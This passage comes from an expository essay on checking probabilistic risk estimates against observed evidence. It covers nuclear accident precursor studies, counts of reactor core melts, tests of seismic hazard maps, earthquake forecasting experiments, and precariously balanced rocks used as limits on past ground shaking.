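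An estimate that depends so much on one accident is very uncertain. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, asked in the preface whether anyone could tell if the expected rate of such accidents in early 1979 was one every 4 years or one every 100. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. Dividing the upper figure by a hundred gives 1 in 22,000, close to the WASH-1400 estimate, and Cottrell thought it quite likely that the two studies did not differ significantly.

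The method can also count the same risk more than once, which Minarick and Kukielka thought might have made their result up to three times too high. Suppose, as an idealized case, that a core melts only if a plant loses grid power while its backup supply is out of order, that grid power fails once in 20 years, and that the backup is out of order 1% of the time. In 10,000 reactor-years there will be about 500 losses of grid power, of which about 5 will melt a core. The analyst counts these 5 in full and adds 0.01 for each of the other 495, because the backup might have been out of order, which comes to about 5 more. The analyst then adds the 5 losses of grid power expected during the 100 reactor-years when the backup is out of order. The total is about 15, three times the true number of core melts.

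The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, applied the same method to the significant precursors but made different assumptions about which backup equipment was available. Its results were substantially lower, and it ranked the events differently. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1983), in *ACRS Report on the Accident Sequence Precursor Study*, reviewed the dispute for the NRC. NRC staff had rechecked some of the events, and their results supported the original study in some cases and the institute in others. The committee thought large differences would probably remain even if both groups used the same event trees, because so much depends on opinion. It also noted that neither group had analyzed its uncertainties, and that the original screening had probably missed at least a tenth of the significant events.

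The committee recommended continuing the program but wanted much more work before anyone treated the numbers as meaningful. The study could identify weaknesses in other risk assessments without an accurate score, and the committee noted that it had highlighted weaknesses in most existing ones, including how they treated harmful actions by operators and complicated events such as the Browns Ferry fire.

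According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts screened 165 reports in 2024 and identified ten precursors. These came from nine events. The NRC counts an event once for each reactor it affects, and a faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania affected two. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. None was a significant precursor. The last significant precursor was in 2002 and involved several problems at the Davis-Besse plant, including damage to the lid of its reactor vessel.

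The NRC found no statistically significant trend in the total risk from precursors over the decade, and it takes the lack of an increase as a sign that its oversight works. This is weak evidence, because two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the total. If the other 72 precursors had all been twice as serious, the total would have risen by only about a third. Generator failures also produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the program's record high.

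Precursor scores have a more basic limitation as a check on risk assessments, because they come from the same kind of model. If every model underestimates the chance of a second generator failing by a factor of ten, each near miss in which one generator fails will also get a score about ten times too low. The sum of the scores may then match the risk assessments closely even though both are wrong. The independent evidence is the event itself, so a score depends less on the model when the event came closer to a core melt. A core melt gets a score of 1 whatever the model predicts, and a score of 0.4 can be too low by a factor of 2.5 at most. A score of 1 in a million depends almost entirely on the model, because the event came nowhere near an accident.

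The program can still expose errors in particular parts of a model. If a risk assessment implies that about three times in a decade a plant in the fleet will lose grid power while one generator is broken, and this happens twelve times, the assessment is probably wrong about that part of the sequence. Minarick and Kukielka made this kind of comparison and found that many of their frequencies and failure probabilities were within a factor of ten of WASH-1400's. That is a loose standard, since tenfold errors in the same direction in three steps would multiply to a factor of 1,000.

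The NRC has been modest about how much the scores prove. Robert Bernero, an NRC official, wrote in the foreword to the 1982 study that it "can help validate or supplement" risk assessments, but that the full meaning and limits of its calculations were unclear. The NRC also uses the program's findings to improve its models, so it cannot then use the same events to validate the revised versions. The models are still incomplete. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them only in 2017, and most leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately.

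### Core melts

The most direct test of the risk estimates is to count the accidents. Raju lists eight reactors that suffered core damage in 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation up to the end of 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima Daiichi (2011). That is about one damaged reactor for every 1,900 reactor-years.

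The NRC's goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the world's reactors had just met it on average, the expected number of core-damage accidents would have been 15,247 / 10,000, or about 1.5. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of eight or more is:

P(N ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ (from n = 0 to 7) e^(−1.52) × 1.52^n / n! ≈ 0.0002

This calculation treats the eight accidents as independent, although the three at Fukushima had the same cause. Raju counts those three separately because each reactor contributes its own years of operation to the total, and he calls the alternative count of six incorrect. Counting them separately is right for estimating the average rate per reactor, but the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and Fukushima is closer to one such event than to three. With six events, the chance rises to about 0.005, which is still small but 25 times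 larger than before.

Raju himself tests much lower figures that reactor vendors and operators have published for newer designs. Westinghouse gives 5.09 in 10 million per reactor-year for its AP1000, Areva gives 7.08 in 10 million for its EPR, and the operator of India's Kudankulam plant gives 1 in 10 million for its Russian-designed reactors. He uses the same gamma update that analysts use for generators, but starts from a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Even when he counts Fukushima as a single accident, the probability that the true rate is as low as the Kudankulam figure is about 4 in 10²⁴. He concludes that the accident record is overwhelming evidence of serious flaws in probabilistic risk assessment.

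### Which accidents and which reactors to count

The result depends on what counts as core damage. One accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and the other melted a single channel of fuel. American risk assessments use definitions that differ in detail, but Siu and colleagues write that all of them describe widespread fuel damage, actual or potential. An analyst could therefore reasonably leave out both Saint-Laurent accidents, and perhaps the partial meltdown at Greifswald. For each count, the following table gives the chance of at least that many accidents over the same 15,247 reactor-years, at three possible average rates.

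| Accidents counted | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight damaged reactors | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Six separate events | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 0.20 | 0.04 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

An average rate of 1 in a million is too low to fit any of these counts. A rate of 1 in 10,000 looks very unlikely if all eight reactors are counted, but is quite compatible with three severe accidents. Other analysts have made these choices differently, and the estimates Siu and colleagues collected from them range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

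The choice of reactors matters as much, and the NRC's staff object to applying a worldwide average to any one plant. Light-water reactors, the type used commercially in the United States, had one core-damage accident there in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues estimate a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. The typical American risk estimate of about 1 in 20,000 falls well inside that range. If that estimate were correct, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17%. The American record is therefore consistent with the American estimates but too short to support them strongly.

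Raju allows for differences in safety between countries. He takes the accident rate in the rest of the world as the starting estimate for a country and scales it by how much safer the country's reactors are thought to be. Assuming that French reactors are twice as safe as others is equivalent to doubling the rest of the world's operating time while keeping the same number of accidents. This adjustment does little to support the vendors' estimates, because new reactors would have to be about 1,000 times safer than the past average of one accident per 1,900 reactor-years to match Westinghouse's figure. A rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years would require only about a tenfold improvement, and estimates for individual American plants already differ by that much.

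### External hazards and learning

Some estimates were not meant to cover an accident like Fukushima. WASH-1400 gave no core damage frequency for earthquakes, or for fires and floods inside the plant. An estimate that leaves out tsunamis can be right about pipe breaks and pump failures even if a tsunami later destroys three reactors, but it is not an estimate of total risk and should not be compared with a safety goal as if it were. Many recent American estimates do include external hazards, although Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for some of them, including tsunamis, are less developed than those for failures inside the plant. They also note that analysts rarely quantify the uncertainty from accidents they may have failed to imagine.

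Owners have also made reactors safer over time, partly in response to the accidents in the count. The estimates that American plant owners completed in the mid-1990s implied about a 10% chance of at least one core-damage accident in a fleet of 100 reactors over ten years. More recent estimates imply about 5%. Part of this drop comes from changes to the plants and part from changes to the models.

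The accident record is also consistent with some improvement. Raju counts five accidents in the world's first 5,000 or so reactor-years, a rate of about one per 1,000 reactor-years. The next 10,000 reactor-years included only Fukushima, which makes the rate about one per 10,000 if it counts as one event and one per 3,400 if it counts as three. This split makes the later period look somewhat better than it should, because that period starts just after an accident.

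Raju tests whether the vendors' figures become plausible if the accident rate falls exponentially as experience accumulates. The probability that the current rate is as low as Westinghouse's figure then rises, but only to about 1 in a trillion with Fukushima counted as one accident. However, he assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial reactors. With six accidents and the full factor of 50, the best-fitting rate for 2012 is about 1 in 30,000, still some sixty times Westinghouse's figure. His cap on improvement therefore nearly rules out the vendors' figures before the accident data are considered. The same calculation is more favorable to the NRC, since 1 in 30,000 is slightly lower than the typical American estimate. If reactors really have become that much safer, the accident record is compatible with the American estimates.

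### What the count can refute

After the Fukushima accident, critics complained that accidents happened more often than the models implied and that the models had not predicted this one. Siu and colleagues answer that a risk assessment does not predict the future. They compare it with a probability model of two dice, in which a total of 7 is the most likely result but comes up only one time in six. They write that the assessment is not necessarily wrong if an unlikely accident happens next.

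This is a fair answer to the complaint about one accident but a weaker one to the complaint about frequency. One roll cannot refute the assumption that a pair of dice is fair, but a hundred rolls without a 7 would, since fair dice would produce that less than once in 10 million tries. Similarly, a long enough accident record can refute an estimated core damage frequency. Siu and colleagues partly accept this, saying that analysts should re-examine their methods if worldwide statistics differ greatly from their models.

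The existing record rules out an average core damage frequency near 1 in a million for the world's commercial reactors. It also makes an average of 1 in 20,000 unlikely, though how unlikely depends on which accidents count. These numbers alone do not support Raju's broader conclusion that the method itself is seriously flawed, because he compares figures for new designs with accidents at older reactors of other designs. A direct test would compare each reactor's accident record with an estimate made for that reactor beforehand.

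Raju mentions an aviation case that comes much closer to such a test. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would vent smoke once in every 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, on the same aircraft model that the estimate described. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. No comparable evidence exists for the newest reactors. An accident at one of them within the first few thousand reactor-years would be strong evidence against a figure of 5 in 10 million, but the same number of years without an accident would barely support it.

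## Earthquake hazard maps against recorded shaking

A reactor risk estimate covers one plant, but an earthquake hazard map gives a figure for every town in a country, so seismologists can pool records from many sites. Estimating the rate of the 475-year level of shaking (the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years) to within about 20% takes about 25 exceedances. Recording that many would take about 12,000 years at one site, or 120 years at a hundred independent sites. Real sites need a longer record than this because one earthquake shakes many of them at once, so they aren't fully independent.

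### How a hazard map is made

Most national maps come from probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023) lists the main components of PSHA: a catalogue of past earthquakes, a model of the zones and faults where earthquakes start, and a ground-motion model.

The analyst uses the catalogue to estimate how many earthquakes each source produces per year and how their magnitudes vary. Magnitudes usually follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The analyst must also choose a maximum magnitude for each source, often with little evidence.

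The ground-motion model then predicts the shaking at a site from the earthquake's magnitude, its distance from the site and the soil type. It gives a median and a standard deviation, because two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a site very differently. One such model, described in *Assessing the characteristics of MEMS stations for ground-motion recording*, draws mainly on recordings from California, Taiwan, Japan, China, Italy, Greece, Türkiye and Alaska. Analysts who use it elsewhere assume that the ground there behaves similarly.

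A program combines these parts for every source, magnitude and distance:

λ(y) = Σᵢ νᵢ Σₘ Σᵣ Pᵢ(m) × Pᵢ(r | m) × P(Y > y | m, r)

Here λ(y) is the average number of times per year that the shaking Y at the site exceeds level y. The term νᵢ is the annual number of earthquakes from source i above some minimum magnitude. Pᵢ(m) is the fraction of them that have magnitude m, and Pᵢ(r | m) is the fraction of those that occur at distance r from the site. The last term, which comes from the ground-motion model, is the chance that an earthquake of that magnitude at that distance shakes the site harder than y.

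Suppose that a town's only source is a fault 20 km away, which produces one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years. The ground-motion model predicts a median peak acceleration of 0.15 g (15% of the acceleration of gravity) for the middle range of magnitudes, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.8. About 12% of those earthquakes will then exceed 0.3 g. With invented figures for the other magnitudes, the sum is:

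Magnitude 5 to 6: 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.00018

Magnitude 6 to 7: 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.12 = 0.00108

Magnitude 7 to 8: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.00030

Total: 0.00156 per year, or once in about 640 years

Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking gives the site's hazard curve. A map shows one point from each site's curve, such as the 475-year level.

Specialists often disagree about the sources, the maximum magnitudes and the ground-motion models, so they use a logic tree, which branches at each disputed choice and gives each option a weight. If one ground-motion model with a weight of 0.6 gives a 1 in 400 annual rate of damaging shaking, and another with a weight of 0.4 gives 1 in 1,000, the weighted mean is 0.0019, or about 1 in 526. Real trees are much larger, with 16 branches for Italy's official map, from about 2004, and about 600 for its proposed replacement. The weights are expert judgments,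 and the spread of results across the branches represents uncertainty due to limited knowledge.

### Counting exceedances

The simplest test of a 475-year map is to count the sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level. If the map is correct, shaking should exceed that level at about 10 of 100 independent sites over 50 years of records. The binomial standard deviation is 3, and the count would fall between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. If the true rate were twice the mapped one, the expected count would be 19, and the test would detect the error about three times in four.

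Suppose instead that the 100 sites form ten groups of ten, and that any earthquake that exceeds the level at one site exceeds it at every site in that group. The expected count is still 10, but the chance of no exceedances is 35%, and the standard deviation rises from 3 to 9.5. The 100 sites provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. If all 100 sites always exceed the level together, the count has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 100.

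Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, measured this effect in a more realistic setting. They simulated 10,000 shaking histories for an imaginary region of about 70,000 square kilometres, using the same assumptions as the region's map, so the map was correct by construction. After 50 years, shaking had exceeded the 500-year level at 10% of sites on average. But in a region as quiet as northwest Europe, the share ranged from almost no sites in some histories to about 90% in others, depending mainly on whether a rare large earthquake had struck. In such a region, a 50-year test could not reliably detect that a map understated the shaking by 93%. In a region 100 times more active, like California, the same test could detect errors larger than about 20% to 30%, though they consider this range too optimistic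 because they left out the very largest earthquakes.

### The dispute after the Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan caused shaking strong enough to damage well-built structures. The government's 2010 hazard map had shown less than a 0.1% chance of such shaking in the area over 30 years, which corresponds to a return period of more than 30,000 years.

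*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the error to a few assumptions. The mapmakers had divided the Japan Trench into segments and assumed that these would not break together, so the largest earthquake they expected there was about magnitude 8. The 2011 earthquake broke five segments. A theory from 1980 had seemed to rule out magnitude 9 earthquakes on such trenches, but it relied on a short record in which few trenches had yet produced one. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted the theory, and geologists had found deposits from a great tsunami that hit the Tohoku coast in 869. The mapmakers had not yet fully accounted for this evidence.

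Geller had gone further in 2011, when he pointed out that Japan's deadly earthquakes since 1979 had all struck places with relatively low mapped probabilities, and concluded that the map and its methods were "flawed and should be discarded". Stein and his co-authors repeated this in a short article that year. Hanks, Beroza and Toda replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012) that the critics had confused records of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

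Geller's comparison is also weak because most damaging earthquakes can strike places with low mapped probabilities even if the map is perfect. If a map gives three zones a 30% chance each of a damaging earthquake and a hundred other zones 3% each, it implies about one such earthquake in the three high-probability zones and three elsewhere. Strong shaking at a few sites does not refute a map either. Calderon and Baker (2026), in *Observed ground motions that exceeded design response spectra*, found that 42 of 15,111 recordings from the western United States exceeded the 2,475-year level of the 2023 national model for at least one frequency of vibration. They did not present this as a test of the model's rates, and it could not be one, because the recordings leave out years without earthquakes.

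These arguments are a better defense of the method than of the Japanese map. A model that does not allow the segments to break together is wrong once they do, however rare the event. Stein and colleagues also proposed milder changes in 2012 than Geller did, asking mapmakers to state their uncertainties and to test maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere in a region.

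### What a fair test requires

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, address the more basic question of how observations can show a hazard model to be wrong if it expresses experts' degrees of belief. They argue that the tester first needs an "experimental concept", a judgment made outside the model about which observations count as repetitions of the same experiment. For example, a tester might record for each year whether shaking in Bucharest exceeded 0.1 g, and treat the years as interchangeable. The model gives a probability distribution for the long-run frequency of such years, combining every branch of its logic tree. A count of exceedances that is very improbable under this combined distribution reveals what Marzocchi and Jordan call an ontological error. The missing magnitude 9 earthquake at Tohoku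 is a good example, because reweighting the branches cannot correct for an event that none of them includes.

As with the diesel generators, they want the tester to calculate this distribution before updating the model with the new data.

Their approach is fairer than testing the mean rate alone, but it makes a vague model hard to refute. Suppose a tree gives equal weight to a 5%, a 10% and a 20% chance of exceedance in 50 years. With 100 independent sites, any count from 2 to 26 exceedances would be acceptable, compared with 5 to 16 for the 10% branch alone. The choice of experiment is also disputable. If a fault tends to produce earthquakes at regular intervals, the years just after an earthquake are safer than the years before it, and the tester should not treat them as interchangeable.

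### Tests of national maps

Iervolino and his co-authors tested three maps of Italy: the official one, its proposed replacement and the 2020 European model. They used 143 recording stations that had operated for long periods between 1973 and 2019. For each map they simulated 500,000 histories of 50 years, in which a single earthquake could shake many stations. The simulations gave the range of counts that a correct map would produce 95% of the time. They also allowed for a 9% chance that a station failed to record an earthquake.

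The maps failed 10 of the 36 tests, always because there were too few exceedances. Eight of the failures were at the 50-year level of shaking. For peak acceleration, the stations recorded 46 exceedances of the official map's 50-year level, below the acceptable range of 76 to 140. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may be due to how analysts remove aftershocks from the catalogue or to remaining gaps in the records. At the 475-year level, which matters more for building design, the official map passed, with 8 exceedances in an acceptable range of 4 to 19. The three maps mostly passed and failed the same tests, although their values can differ by more than 35% at a site, so the tests offer little help in choosing between them.

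All the maps passed at the 2,475-year level, but the test had little power to reject them. The stations should have recorded about two exceedances, and the acceptable range for the official map's peak acceleration was 0 to 5. If the true rate were twice the mapped one, the expected count would be four or five, which is still within that range.

Testing maps of rarer shaking requires longer records. For the centuries before seismometers, historians and seismologists can assign each place an intensity, a grade based on what people felt and what was damaged. Geological evidence, such as balanced rocks, goes back further. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) collects comparisons from five countries. The Italian row uses a 2,500-year map, and the others use 475-year maps.

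| Region | Years of records | Sites | Sites predicted to exceed the map | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 2,687 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | not given | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | 961 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 3,995 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 5,307 | 33% | 3% |

All five maps appear to overstate the shaking. If a correct map were equally likely to come out too high or too low, all five would come out too high only one time in 32. But the maps give accelerations and the historical records give intensities, so Salditch and colleagues had to convert one into the other. They attribute most of the discrepancy to the conversion formulas, which work well for average shaking but overestimate the intensity of the unusually strong shaking that dominates the hazard. Correcting the formula for California reduced the gap between prediction and observation by 40% to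 70%, which would still leave 7 to 13 percentage points. They expect similar improvements elsewhere but have not shown them. They found no evidence of a systematic problem with the modeling, a much more favorable conclusion than the one Stein, a coauthor, endorsed in 2011.

Manea, Danciu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania*, applied Marzocchi and Jordan's approach to 12 cities with 220 to 322 years of records. They converted intensities into accelerations, counted how often shaking had exceeded 0.1 g and 0.2 g, and compared the counts with 10,000 curves sampled from the model's logic tree. The model passed at 0.1 g in ten cities according to their table, or nine according to their text, and at 0.2 g in eleven. They found no reason to reject the model.

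The test's pass mark is questionable because a city fails if the probability of exactly the observed count is below 5%. Even if a perfect model expects 100 exceedances, exactly 100 would occur only 4% of the time, so the model would fail. Bucharest failed at 0.2 g with five exceedances, but the model gives about a 10% chance of five or more, which most statisticians would not treat as a failure. The twelve results are also less independent than they look, since 39 of the 58 earthquakes in the data came from one small area, Vrancea.

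Another limitation of all the tests that use historical records is that their data are not fully independent of the models. The researchers in Romania collected intensities that the modelers had not used directly in their ground-motion models, but the same large earthquakes appear in the catalogues that modelers use to estimate earthquake rates, so such a comparison is only partly validation in the strict sense.

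### Forecasts fixed in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of seismologists, avoids this problem by testing only forecasts made before the earthquakes occur. Modelers submit their code, and the group agrees in advance on the region, the data and the statistical tests. According to *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, staff at the testing centre checked that each program reproduced its developer's results, then ran it on a separate machine for weeks or months before admitting it to the experiment. After that, the forecasts ran automatically.

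In California, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 of them with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that followed. Fifteen models forecast the locations acceptably. For the number of earthquakes, only two models passed a test that assumed a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed one that assumed a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the way earthquakes cluster. One model forecast 678 earthquakes over a period that had 579. If earthquakes were independent, the standard deviation would be about 26 and the forecast would clearly be wrong, but a difference of that size is unremarkable when they cluster.

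All the models available at the time forecast too few earthquakes for the days when the largest sequences began, including the sequence of the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in 2010. Their forecasts, issued at midnight, gave little indication of a coming large earthquake unless the area was already active. Most models did much better over the following two weeks, when they were forecasting aftershocks. The experiment therefore tested short-term clustering more than the long-term rates behind a hazard map, and it did not test predictions of shaking.

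It also provides little evidence about the largest earthquakes, because there are so few of them. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, a region with 597 above magnitude 3.95 in 11 years should have about 0.6 above magnitude 6.95. Recording ten of those would take about 185 years, and recording ten above magnitude 7.95 would take ten times as long. Extending the experiment to the whole world would help, but Stein and colleagues put the global rate of magnitude 9 earthquakes at less than one per decade.

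## Balanced rocks as evidence of shaking that did not happen

In parts of California and Nevada, boulders weighing several tons rest on bases so narrow that moderate shaking would tip them over. If one has stood that way for 10,000 years, shaking that strong has probably not struck the site in that time. Seismometers have been running for only about a century, so a boulder can provide a much longer record of a single site. The record is crude because it shows only that shaking never became strong enough to topple the boulder.

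Seismologists class these boulders as fragile geological features, along with natural arches, thin rock spires and undamaged cavities in volcanic rock. James Brune, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, began publishing on them in 1992. He studied boulders at Yucca Mountain, the Nevada ridge where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. According to High Country News' *Balanced rocks can tell us about earthquake risk*, he doubted that they could survive shaking stronger than 0.3 or 0.4 g, and began to suspect that other scientists had overestimated how strongly the ground could shake.

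### The chance that a rock survives

*Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions* (Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) sets out a calculation that researchers later adapted for sites in California and New Zealand. It gives the chance that a balanced rock would still be standing if the site's hazard curve were correct. If that chance is very low, the curve is probably too high.

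The calculation needs two measurements. The rock's fragility is the probability that it topples at each level of shaking, and its fragility age is the time since it took its present unstable shape. The annual rate of toppling, γ, is a sum over bands of shaking:

γ = Σₐ P(topples | a) × ν(a)

Here ν(a) is the number of times per year that the peak shaking falls in band a, which the analyst gets from the hazard curve. If the risk is steady and independent from year to year, the probability that the rock is still standing after T years is:

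P(standing) = e^(−γT)

In an invented example, a hazard model and a rock's fragility combine as follows:

0.2 to 0.4 g: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

0.4 to 0.6 g: 0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.00025

Above 0.6 g: 0.00015 × 1 = 0.00015

Total: 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years

If the rock has been fragile for 10,000 years, its chance of surviving is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Under a model with half the rates, it would topple once in 4,000 years on average, and its chance would be e^(−2.5), or about 8%. Researchers usually reject a hazard curve when the chance of survival is below 5%, a convention that Baker and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. The zero-event bound for this rock rules out toppling more often than once in about 3,300 years.

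### How easily the rock would fall

The simplest estimate of fragility uses only the rock's shape. The analyst builds a three-dimensional model from photographs, draws a line from the point where the rock would pivot to its centre of mass, and measures the angle α between that line and the vertical. A steady sideways acceleration of g × tan α would tip the rock. For an angle of 10 degrees, this is 0.18 g. But an earthquake pushes back and forth, and may pull the rock upright before it falls. Experiments show that toppling a rock in an earthquake takes about 30% more acceleration on average, or 0.23 g in this case.

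A long push topples a rock more easily than a short one of the same strength, so a single threshold is still too simple. Anooshehpoor, Brune and Zeng (2004), in *Methodology for Obtaining Constraints on Ground Motion from Precariously Balanced Rocks*, studied sites in the Mojave Desert about 15 km from the San Andreas fault. The rocks implied a limit of about 0.5 g if past earthquakes produced mostly rapid vibrations, but about 0.4 g if the shaking resembled that of the 1999 Izmit earthquake in Turkey.

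Researchers have since used shake-table experiments to fit formulas that give a rock's probability of toppling from the strength of the shaking and how long its pulses last. In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) applied both the simple threshold and the newer method to the same rock. The threshold was 0.23 g, but the newer method gave a median of 0.45 g. Many early studies relied on such thresholds, and an analyst who used the lower figure could reject a correct hazard model.

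The contact between the rock and its base is another source of error. Researchers sometimes tilt a rock slightly to measure the force it resists, but this one weighed about ten tons and stood high on an outcrop. They could not inspect its underside without removing it, so they assumed a 90% range of 0.27 to 0.74 g for the median. Computer simulations may eventually narrow such ranges. In *Validating Physics-engine Simulations of Precariously Balanced Rocks for Hazards Applications* (2026), simulations reproduced 75% of the toppling outcomes in shake-table experiments, and most mismatches occurred at levels of shaking where a block might or might not fall.

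### How long it has stood

Brune's early evidence of age was rock varnish, a dark coating that builds up on exposed surfaces in deserts. Varnish gives only a minimum age, since a surface may have been bare for a long time before the coating formed. The main alternative is beryllium-10, a rare isotope that cosmic rays produce in rock near the surface. At sea level they produce about four atoms a year in each gram of quartz, so an unshielded surface there with 80,000 atoms per gram would have been exposed for about 20,000 years.

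Soil partly shields most surfaces of a balanced rock from cosmic rays before the rock emerges from the ground, and neighbouring rock does so afterwards. Early beryllium dates were ambiguous because researchers had not allowed for either kind of shielding. Rood, Anooshehpoor and colleagues describe a newer method in *Testing seismic hazard models with Be-10 exposure ages for precariously balanced rocks* (2012). It combines several beryllium measurements per rock with a model of the rock's shape and history. At Grass Valley in southern California, the method gave an age of 18,700 ± 2,800 years.

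Even an accurate exposure date may not give the fragility age, which is the time since the rock became precarious. For example, a surface may be 20,000 years old although the rock became precarious only 5,000 years ago. If a model predicts shaking strong enough to topple the rock once every 4,000 years on average, the rock's chance of surviving is 29%. An analyst who used the older date would calculate 0.7% and reject the model.

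Baker and colleagues tested how age and fragility affect the limit on past shaking implied by a Yucca Mountain rock nicknamed Matt-cubed. Beryllium and similar isotopes gave an age of about 70,000 years, while rock varnish gave at least 15,000. Using the younger age weakened the limit considerably. They also modeled the rock becoming gradually more fragile over 200,000 years, using two different curves, and the choice of curve made almost no difference. When they varied the ages and fragilities of five rocks at the site, all five still conflicted with the average hazard curve.

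### Tests in Nevada and southern California

*Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California* (Brune, 1996) documents more than 50 precarious rocks near Victorville, about 30 km from the San Andreas fault. To check that large earthquakes topple such rocks, Brune also searched near the sites of historic ones, mostly with binoculars from the road. He found no groups of precarious rocks within 15 km of the zones where those earthquakes had released the most energy. This supports the inference that precarious rocks indicate an absence of strong shaking, though a roadside search can miss rocks, and some of those places may never have had any.

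In 1999, seismologists compared two standard hazard models with precarious rocks at 26 sites in Nevada. Most of the rocks were inconsistent with both models at more than 95% confidence, although the estimates of the rocks' ages and toppling accelerations were preliminary. The inconsistency disappeared at most sites when the researchers removed the models' background earthquakes, which can strike anywhere in a zone, and kept only those on known faults.

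They also suspected a common shortcut in handling random variation. A ground-motion model's standard deviation comes from recordings at many sites, but analysts treat it as the variation from one earthquake to the next at a single site. If the ground between an earthquake source and a site always weakens the shaking, this method treats that permanent difference as random and predicts too many extreme values at the site.

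The Yucca Mountain project produced the clearest contradiction. Its 1998 hazard study implied a peak acceleration of 3 g once in a million years and 11 g once in 100 million. The rock beneath the ridge contains cavities that formed 12.8 million years ago as volcanic deposits cooled, and none shows appreciable earthquake damage. Baker and colleagues calculated that under the study's average hazard curve, shaking would damage the cavities at a rate of 4.5 in a million per year:

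P(undamaged) = e^(−0.0000045 × 12,800,000) = e^(−57.6) ≈ 10⁻²⁵

The rates would have to be 19 times lower to give even a 5% chance of survival. The balanced rocks on the ridge also contradicted the average curve, but at much lower levels of shaking. Baker and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the 1998 ground-motion models predicted stronger shaking than later models do. Some of the lowest curves in the study's logic tree were compatible with the evidence.

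*Consistency of Precariously Balanced Rocks with Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* (Purvance, Brune and colleagues, 2008) helped to replace fixed toppling thresholds with probabilities in work on California's balanced rocks. *Assumed Background Seismicity as a Partial Explanation for Discrepancies* (Brune, Biasi and colleagues, 2010) then found rocks at several sites in the state that were inconsistent with the 2,475-year shaking level on the 2008 hazard maps. It again attributed part of the discrepancy to background earthquakes. The model placed earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 within 20 km of the rocks, often where the bedrock was well exposed and geologists had mapped no fault capable of producing them. At some sites these earthquakes accounted for half or more of the hazard.

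*Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA* (2022) reports a test of ground-motion models against 20 balanced rocks, between about 1,000 and 50,000 years old. None of the models was consistent with the survival of all 20. Removing the model that conflicted with the most rocks lowered the average estimate of shaking at a 2,475-year return period by only 2% to 7%, but narrowed the range between the 5th and 95th percentile estimates by 10% to 36%.

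### Diablo Canyon and the San Andreas fault

In a 2020 study, Rood and colleagues examined seven rocks on the California coast near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The rocks are blocks of chert, a hard rock, on old sea stacks now above the reach of the waves. The main earthquake hazard comes from the Hosgri fault, about 6 km offshore.

These rocks became precarious as the blocks around them fell away, and each fall exposed fresh surfaces to cosmic rays. The researchers dated 31 samples from those surfaces. The ages ran from 17,000 to 95,000 years, and the six in the youngest cluster averaged 21,000 years, with a 90% range of ±2,400 years. They took this average as the fragility age of all seven rocks. To estimate how much beryllium the samples might have contained before exposure, they also measured it in rock that waves are still cutting. They subtracted this amount, which was about 7%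 of the total.

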